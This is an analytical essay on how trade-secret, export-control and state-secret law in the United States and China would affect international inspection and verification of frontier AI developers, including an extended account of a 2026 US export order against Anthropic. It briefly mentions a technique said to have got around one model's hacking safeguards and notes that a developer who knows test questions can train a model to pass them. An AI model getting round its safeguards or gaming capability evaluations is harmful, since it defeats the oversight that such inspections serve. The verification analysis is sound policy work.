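# When AI Firms Are National Champions: Trade Secrets, State Secrets and International Inspection

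## Trade secrets, state secrets and the data an international body would need

Under proposed international inspections of AI developers, a body answerable to several states would examine a company's models and records and judge what the models can do. The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train these models. The companies keep what they know about them confidential for commercial reasons, and their governments increasingly want to keep the same information from foreigners for security reasons. These two motives lead to different rules about who may agree to share it.

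A state might sign an agreement to halt the training of any model that reaches a set capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. A year later, another signatory might suspect that a developer in that state has kept training a model after it reached that capability. An international body would then have to make a capability finding, a formal conclusion that the model can or cannot do the thing in question. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, says it would help to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Satellite images can help to find a data centre, but most of the other information is in the developer's files.

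No international body now has a general right to open those files. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by heads of government and ministers, asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. By 22 September 2026, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it, but the United States and China had not, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Canada wants a global safety board, and on 3 December its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still urging other countries to set one up quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

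The European Commission, which acts for 27 states, comes closest to being an exception. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to request access to a model to evaluate it. But the Act covers models that a company places on the European market, and neither the US nor China has agreed to accept the Commission's judgement on when training must stop. American developers have separately agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but this national arrangement gives other states no access.

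### What the developer knows, and what it is worth

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the verifier two tasks. It has to confirm that the computing a developer declares did what the developer claims, including producing the reported test results, and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. A halt needs both checks, because an accurate test of one model is no use if a stronger one is being trained in another building.

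Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told Congress in May 2025 what frontier developers most need to protect. In the hearing record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), she puts the models themselves first and adds the algorithmic secrets behind them, the datasets and the hardware designs. An inspector's list would differ slightly, because an inspector could learn little about what a model can do from chip designs but a good deal from operating records, which Toner does not list.

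Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector who had them could run the model on any task, so they are the best evidence of its abilities, though an unskilled tester can still miss some. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner 2026, an updated version of the 2025 statement). A thief who copied it could run and modify the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

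Algorithmic methods include the design of the model, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. Knowing them would help an inspector judge how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and so whether a modest-looking training run might produce a strong model. But Toner points out that such a secret may fit into a single sentence. Researchers regularly carry these secrets in their heads from one employer to the next, and an inspector could do the same without meaning to.

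Training records cover the datasets, the settings of each run and the saved intermediate versions of the model. A developer could use them to attest how much computing and data a run used, how many parameters the model has and whether it was trained on particular types of data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists all of these as facts worth verifying. The records would also link the model being inspected to the run that produced it, so that a developer could not substitute a weaker model. A rival would mainly want the datasets. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers, and Toner thinks much of it could probably help to train advanced models.

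Computing logs show which chips ran which job, and for how long. Inspectors could use them to estimate the size of a training run:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips work at 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days. Some proposals, among them *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would make treaty duties depend on this kind of total. The total is a poor measure of capability, because better methods get more out of the same chips. Logs are better evidence that a run stopped on the day the state says it did, and that no large block of chip time is unaccounted for.

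A competitor would want that 40 per cent figure because it shows how efficiently the developer works. Military planners would look at facts such as location and computing capacity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that even facts this basic could reveal other strategically sensitive information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly encourages developers to build AI data centres well away from sensitive military installations.

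Test results bear most directly on the finding. Sharing them also does the least commercial damage, since a score on a hacking test does not tell a competitor how to train the model. Toner includes them in the information that companies could share without losing competitiveness, provided they disclose it appropriately. But test results may be what a defence ministry most wants to keep secret. In April 2026 Andrew Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China could not try out Anthropic's Mythos model and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn (2026) added that AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities. A detailed report of what such a model broke into, and how, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service even if it never obtained the model's weights.

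Inspectors also have reason to keep their tests secret. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knows the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

### Three kinds of secrecy

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a firm keeps confidential and may choose to disclose. United States law also requires the owner to take reasonable measures to protect it. The firm can show the secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection, which ends if the firm publishes the secret. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that an algorithm that a system has learned can be a company's trade secret even if no employee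 knows how it works. That reasoning seems to apply to model weights, which no one can understand just by reading them.

Security-controlled information can be shared with foreigners only with government permission, for example under export control, though it is not formally secret. A state secret is information whose disclosure the state forbids on security grounds, whoever produced it. The American counterpart, classified information, is generally narrower, because the executive order on classification applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it.

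| | Trade secret | Security-controlled information | State secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The firm | Usually the firm | The state, or a firm that holds it under state rules |
| Who may waive secrecy | The firm | The firm, but only with a government licence | The classifying authority |
| Who may see it | Anyone the firm admits | In the US, citizens and permanent residents; others may need a licence | People with a clearance and a need to know |
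| Maximum US criminal penalty for an individual | None for an owner who discloses; 10 years in prison for theft, 15 if it is meant to benefit a foreign government | 20 years and $1 million for a wilful violation | Generally 10 years; life, or in some cases death, for passing defence information to a foreign government |

The log of the imaginary 90-day run could pass through all three columns. It lists the chips in use, the training settings and the breakdowns hour by hour, and some test scores every few days.

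As long as the log is a trade secret, an international body can ask the developer for it. The firm's lawyers might black out the settings, insist that inspectors view the log in a reading room and make them sign a confidentiality agreement. If the firm refuses, its government can pass a law requiring it to cooperate.

Then the government informs the firm that technical data on models of this class need an export licence. The log is unchanged, and the firm still owns it. Its engineers can keep reading it, except perhaps those who are foreign nationals. But most members of an international inspection team will be foreigners, so the firm's consent is no longer enough to show them the log. A licensing officer might let the firm share the chip-hours but not the settings, or share data with a Norwegian inspector but not a Chinese one.

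Later the firm continues the run under a classified defence contract, and the government classifies the log. Even if the log never leaves the firm's servers, the chief executive cannot show it to a board member who lacks a clearance, let alone to an inspector, and may not be allowed to confirm that it exists.

### From the firm's consent to the state's

A firm can consent to disclose a trade secret, but only the state can release a state secret, and under export control both must agree. If a company withholds a trade secret, an international body can turn to the government, which signed the agreement and has power over the company. This doesn't work when the log is a state secret, because the same government forbids its release and is also the party whose compliance is in doubt.

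The body could draw its own conclusion from a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, one may presume that a state which will not cooperate is hiding a violation. That presumption seems weaker for AI, because a government whose developer has kept every promise might still refuse to share the log to avoid exposing the country's computing capacity or its military work.

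Safeguards that reassure a company may not reassure a state. Harack observes that companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, while states fear other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Confidential computing is a chip feature that allows an agreed program to run on data without exposing the data. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not assume that it could keep state secrets from a determined United States or China.

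Toner is more hopeful. She told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that what the public most needs to know overlaps little with what firms most need to protect. Where the two do overlap, she said, a firm could use secure government channels, or auditors who work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. Both remedies are easiest inside one country, and even there the subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, doubted them. He called a protective order "just a promise" and one that people have historically not kept. Villasenor warned at the same hearing that policymakers abroad have less reason to worry about the trade secrets of American firms. His objection applies fully to an international body, some of whose members may have competing developers at home. Toner replies in part that sensitive information already sits inside the companies, where spies can go after it. The risk of sharing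 it with inspectors should be compared with that existing exposure, not with perfect secrecy.

Governments also have a stake in AI companies' trade secrets. Toner's written 2025 testimony, published by CSET, calls protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies a critical national security interest of the United States. A government that takes this view has begun to treat those companies as national champions, meaning firms whose success the state treats as a national interest and supports or directs accordingly. The label covers several relationships between state and firm, which affect consent differently.

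A state can favour a firm with subsidies, tax credits, large orders or help against spies. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington suggested treating AI companies like critical infrastructure and named tax credits as one possible incentive. A favoured firm can still agree to an inspection, though it may hesitate to displease the state that supports it.

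Direction is the power to command or forbid, by order, licence or contract. A government can direct a company without favouring it or owning shares in it, even when the two are on bad terms. It can also use this power to make the decision about inspectors in the firm's place. The United States and China both intervened over company information in 2026, the United States with a June order to Anthropic and China with new rules on trade secrets.

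Owning shares in a firm gives the state votes, and sometimes a board seat, so it takes part in the firm's decisions. Ownership alone does not make the firm's files state secrets.

None of the three ensures that the government knows what is in the files. Toner told the Senate in 2026 that Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into private companies' development of frontier AI, whereas technologies of similar strategic importance once came from the government and firms close to it. An American official could therefore refuse to give an international body a training log that no one in the government has read.

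## How United States law puts a developer's secrets under state control

American law gives the government several ways to take over a developer's decision about disclosure. They range in strength from a voluntary review to a nuclear statute that can make a private discovery secret as soon as someone makes it. No law puts the files of all frontier AI developers under state control. An inspector's chance of seeing a particular training log therefore depends on what the government has ordered its developer to do and what government work the developer has taken on.

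### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which goes some way towards giving officials the visibility that Toner found lacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The process had to include a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with officials.

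Participation under the order is voluntary, and officials must protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of whatever a developer hands over. The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

The review does create new secrets, though. If the NSA runs its own tests on a model, the results are government information, and officials can classify them even though the firm owns the model. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate". A developer that learned this way that its model had crossed the threshold probably could not tell an international body, even though that body's own capability finding might depend on the same question. The developer could still run its own tests and share those results.

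Some classified testing predates the order. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

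Much less is public about what has happened under the order. In early August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but The Next Web reported that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others accepted it at a White House meeting on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of the terms, citing people familiar with them. The framework apparently covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national-security risk. During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited access. If that account is right, a firm that volunteers for review accepts state limits on the use of its own product.

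By 13 October the administration had not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials had separately asked developers to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute models before release, but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

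*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Some evidence supports this. In June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners because the government asked it to, although no law required it to agree. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. The department had used one of those tools on Anthropic the month before.

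### The export order to Anthropic

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most items under these rules can go to most countries without a licence. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. So in early June 2026, export law did not stop an American developer from showing its weights to a visitor from a country such as Norway.

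BIS or the Commerce Secretary can privately tell a company, through an is-informed letter, that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule.

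On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. It offered Claude Mythos 5 only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign national inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the restriction also covered the company's own foreign employees.

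The letter did not restrict use by Americans. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, and Lutnick had threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the government gave its evidence to the company orally and did not publish it. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain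 risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and several commentators wondered whether the letter was a further punishment.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick named this risk in the letter.

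Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the order. In a second letter, dated 26 June, he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations, together with their foreign staff. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, so Fable 5, the model Anthropic had built for the public, remained subject to the order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

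On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick warned that he could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

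Fable 5 became available again to users around the world on 1 July, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted. It had chosen to limit access to the Mythos models in April, when it judged their hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, and export law played no part in that decision. A foreign bank that wanted Mythos in July no longer needed the Commerce Department to license the transfer, but it did need Anthropic to accept it as a partner. Although the law left that choice to Anthropic, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the company was working with the government on which further partners, including foreign ones, to admit.

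### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubt the letter mainly because a customer who uses Fable receives no part of the model. The customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

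Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares chatbots with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. The regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. According to the essay, Commerce will probably point to distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the essay argues, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

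BIS's past advice supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in Congress when the letter went out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) interprets the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims.

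The military-intelligence ground is weak for a different reason, which is that the regulation concerns users in named countries, while the letter applied to all foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear. Commerce could reply that a control limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade, because anyone can use an online model from any country.

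Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer from Fable that helped someone build such a tool might therefore be controlled technology itself. That argument would justify blocking particular answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

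Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies, and if not, why it believed it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Kessler gave part of an answer in July, in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. A newspaper had reported that Amazon's chief executive complained to the White House, but Kessler denied that the department had acted because of a telephone call. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that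 was CAISI's job. His replies defended the department's procedure and its judgement of the risk, but did not explain why answering a foreigner's question is an export.

A court might have settled that. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that builds litigation software on Anthropic's models and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The legal theory behind the letter therefore remains untested, and the department can use it again. Another plaintiff would find it hard to win, because the Act exempts export control decisions from the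 ordinary judicial review of agency action, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The doubts about remote access are of limited use to an international inspection, because they would help only inspectors who send test questions to a model on the developer's servers, not those who want to examine weights, training code or technical records. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control, since they are the technology itself, and even the Harvard essay concedes that letting a foreign employee work directly with weights is probably a release.

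Sending American inspectors instead would not help much, because the rules also count international organisations as foreign persons. A US citizen on the inspection team might be allowed to read a controlled log in California, but would need a licence to send notes on it to the organisation's headquarters or to share them with a foreign colleague, even within the United States.

Commerce imposed the licence requirement in its June letter without formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but those departments review licence applications. An inspection that needs a licence could therefore depend on the agreement of all four departments.

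Export controls do not cover published information. If a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download, inspectors can download them, though the model's training records may never have been public. A licence requirement also does not stop a firm from showing a controlled log to an auditor in Chicago who is a US citizen and works for an American company.

### Classification

That auditor could not see a classified log without a clearance. However, the government can impose this kind of secrecy on much less of what a developer knows.

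Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government. It must concern one of eight listed subjects, such as intelligence activities, weapons of mass destruction, or scientific and technological matters related to national security. And the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause.

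Frontier AI easily meets the third condition and often the fourth. The second protects a private developer. Suppose a company, using its own money and its own chips, discovers a training method that would greatly improve a model's ability to attack power grids. Even if the NSA thought this the most dangerous technical fact in the country, it could not classify it under the order. The government can regulate the company in many ways, but a letter demanding an export licence does not seem to bring the firm's own research under government "control", which the order defines as the power of the agency that *originated* the information to regulate access to it.

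Government contracts change this, because anything a firm produces for the government meets the second condition. A company that wants classified work signs a security agreement and obtains a clearance for its premises. Each contract comes with a specification of which information is classified and at what level. The firm's employees must mark new documents accordingly, so the agency has decided what outsiders may see before the documents are written.

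This does not cover everything the contractor knows. Under the government's industrial security rules, 32 C.F.R. part 117, information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. Buying access to a commercial model meets neither condition, so the weights remain the firm's trade secret. If the firm then trains a version of the model on intelligence reports, the new weights incorporate classified material and may be able to reproduce parts of it. The agency would almost certainly classify that version, but the commercial version's status would not change.

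The government could also have bought the grid-attack method in the earlier example, or a share in it, and then classified it. The order does not require the owner to sell.

Classified and commercial work can be difficult to separate within a company. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House. Records of those operations would be some of the best evidence of what the model can do to a defended network, but the company could not show them to an international body. Similarly, if a firm runs classified jobs in the same data centre as its commercial training, it has to black out those jobs in its computing logs before an inspector arrives. The inspector then sees a block of unexplained chip time, which is what an undeclared training run would look like.

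More of this work is probably coming. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memorandum of 5 June calls for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies, and directs the agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. The memorandum cannot by itself turn private research into classified information, but it can lead to more contracts under which that research can be classified.

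American agencies may share even classified information with foreign governments and international organisations such as NATO when they judge that the benefit to the United States outweighs the risk and that the recipient will protect it.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Congress has passed two laws that go further than the classification order and let the government impose secrecy on people who never worked for it. The milder is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent and Trademark Office screens patent applications and shows sensitive ones to the Defense Department and other agencies. If an agency head concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner must order the applicant to keep it secret and must withhold the patent, even when the government has no property interest in the invention.

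A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates the order by disclosing the invention can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. The inventor can ask for permission to show the invention to particular people, and can claim compensation for losses the order causes. Around 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them on inventions the government had funded or had some other interest in.

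The law can reach private work in computing. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order at the NSA's request. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

The Act applies only to people who file for patents. Most AI developers keep their training methods as trade secrets, so they never file patent applications for them. Firms generally do not patent weights, logs or test results either. An inspector is more likely to encounter a secrecy order on a chip design or a data-centre component, and could often reach a finding about a model's capabilities without seeing either.

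### Restricted data and the SILEX process

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of enriched uranium or plutonium, and on the use of these materials to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified. The definition does not depend on who produced the data or who paid for it, and no official needs to classify the data first. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists.

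The government has applied this to a privately developed process. In the early 1990s Silex Systems, a Sydney company, began work on a new way of enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share for use in reactors or, at much higher levels, in bombs. The company's process, SILEX, uses lasers tuned to excite molecules containing uranium-235 so that they can be separated from the rest. It seemed likely to be cheaper than the centrifuges in use elsewhere, but many experts on nuclear proliferation feared that a laser plant would be small enough to hide.

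In 1996 Silex licensed the process to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which took over much of the cost of development. Three years later the American and Australian governments signed an agreement on how to exchange and protect the technology. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy announced that certain privately generated information about the process was restricted data. Australia classified the technology as well. The information qualified as restricted data because it concerned the production of enriched uranium. The department did not have to buy the invention or show that Silex had produced it for the government.

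Silex still owned the process, and in 2006 it licensed it to General Electric, a deal that needed the American government's approval. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a full-scale plant in North Carolina, though General Electric never built it. The commission could not describe the process in public, but it could reach a formal finding because its staff held the clearances to examine the details. Silex had lost the right to decide who else could examine them. The American Physical Society asked the commission to make a proliferation assessment part of such licensing, and the commission refused. Scientists without clearances had to argue about the risk without seeing the details of the process.

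SILEX may be the only case in which the department has publicly announced such a decision about private information. It shows that the power exists, but its limits remain unclear, especially the constitutional ones. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government abandoned the case after other publications printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on whether the government can use the Act to silence a private citizen without violating the First Amendment.

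Congress has passed no equivalent of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act for AI. To do so, it would have to define which facts about a model are secret from the moment they exist, and a definition broad enough to cover training methods would also cover much of what university researchers publish. The 1954 Act already affects AI in one way. If a tester gets a model to produce accurate details of a nuclear weapon design that the government has not declassified, the transcript may be restricted data, regardless of who ran the test or owns the model.

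## How Chinese law puts a developer's secrets under state control

Unlike the American classification order, China's State Secrets Law does not protect a private developer's independent research from classification, so that research could in principle become a state secret while the developer still owned it. Most of what Chinese AI firms know probably starts out as an ordinary trade secret, and China changed its trade secret rules in 2026.

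### The trade secret rules of June 2026

The *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), or Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets, took effect on 1 June, eleven days before Anthropic received the American export order. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces the law against unfair competition, wrote them to replace rules from 1995. They list data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the technical information that a firm can protect. Interim results and failed experiments can qualify too. The conditions for protection are much the same as in the United States, including the requirement that the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect the information.

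A developer can therefore protect its weights, computing logs and records of abandoned training runs as trade secrets. *The Protection of Trade Secrets in China* (Albrecht, 2026) adds training datasets and records of changes between versions of an algorithm. In August SAMR publicised what it called China's first trade secret enforcement case over an industry-specific large model. MLex's *China charts broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* (2026) reports that the protection covered source code and other technical information behind such systems.

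In the Euronews report *New trade secret rules*, Desmarais describes any undisclosed algorithm, dataset or program as a trade secret under the new rules. That description is too broad, because an algorithm does not qualify if the firm leaves it unprotected.

The provisions describe eight kinds of safeguard that count as reasonable, including confidentiality agreements, restricted rooms, encryption and the return of files by departing staff. For remote work and cross-border cooperation, they mention tiered access rights, masked data and records of who did what. A firm does not have to adopt all eight, as long as its measures suit the value of the secret. A Chinese developer could let foreign inspectors read a training log under such safeguards without losing legal protection for it. The provisions already cover a similar case, in which people who learn a secret through inspection or certification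 must keep it if the owner requires them to.

Anyone who steals or misuses a trade secret faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (about $14,500 to $145,000). In serious cases, including those that harm national interests, the fine can reach 5 million yuan. The provisions also apply to infringements outside China that disrupt the Chinese market or harm Chinese businesses, so an inspector who leaked a log in Geneva could in theory face a penalty in China.

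None of these penalties applies to an owner who chooses to disclose. An employee who gave the log to an international body against the firm's wishes would be in a weaker position. An exception protects people who lawfully disclose secrets to expose crimes or protect national security, but it covers disclosure to "state organs, statutory bodies performing administrative functions, and their staff" (China IP Law Update, *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations*, 2026, English translation). This probably doesn't include an international inspectorate.

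Commentators disagree about why China made these changes. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026), a post on a legal blog, treats them mainly as an overdue update to administrative rules. Efforts to revise the 1995 rules began at least ten years earlier, and the greatest pressure came from domestic problems, such as departing employees taking files and thieves copying them electronically. The provisions are only a departmental rule, which ranks below a statute and cannot widen the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Few firms, Chinese or foreign, have used this kind of administrative enforcement.

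Desmarais sees them instead as the latest in a series of moves to protect AI secrets, alongside travel limits on AI staff and the order to Meta to undo its purchase of the start-up Manus. In *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Cheng (2026) writes that China is strengthening safeguards as competition in AI intensifies. Albrecht, on a European Commission website, calls trade secret protection an integral part of China's innovation and competition policy.

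The provisions fit the first explanation better. The Supreme People's Court had already listed algorithms, data and computer programs as protectable information in 2020. Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026) stresses the rise in fines from the old maximum of 200,000 yuan, but the statute had allowed fines of 5 million yuan since 2019. Competition with the United States may still affect which cases SAMR pursues. Either way, the provisions give firms a remedy against theft without letting officials veto what a firm discloses.

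### Who decides what is a state secret

Officials do get a veto if the information is a state secret. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), revised in February 2024 and in force since May, defines state secrets as "matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests". Officials must identify them through legal procedures and limit who may know them and for how long. The subjects include defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and any other matter that the national secrecy administration adds. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept this broad definition.

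Chinese law has three levels of state secrets. A leak of top secret information would cause extremely serious harm to national security and interests, a leak at the middle level would cause serious harm, and a leak at the lowest level would cause harm. Information can normally be kept secret for up to 30 years at the top level, 20 at the middle level and 10 at the lowest.

Under China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, the person handling a matter proposes classifying it as a state secret, and the head of the organisation or someone the head has appointed approves the proposal (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart*, 2024). Central and provincial bodies, and others they authorise, can use all three levels of secrecy, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two. An organisation that produces material that it lacks the authority to classify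 must protect it at once and ask a higher body to decide. The national or provincial secrecy administration settles disputes.

Investigators also ask the secrecy administration for an appraisal when they need to know whether information a suspect disclosed was a state secret, and at what level. The law requires organisations to mark secret files, including electronic ones, but officials can use this procedure to examine an unmarked file that has already been leaked.

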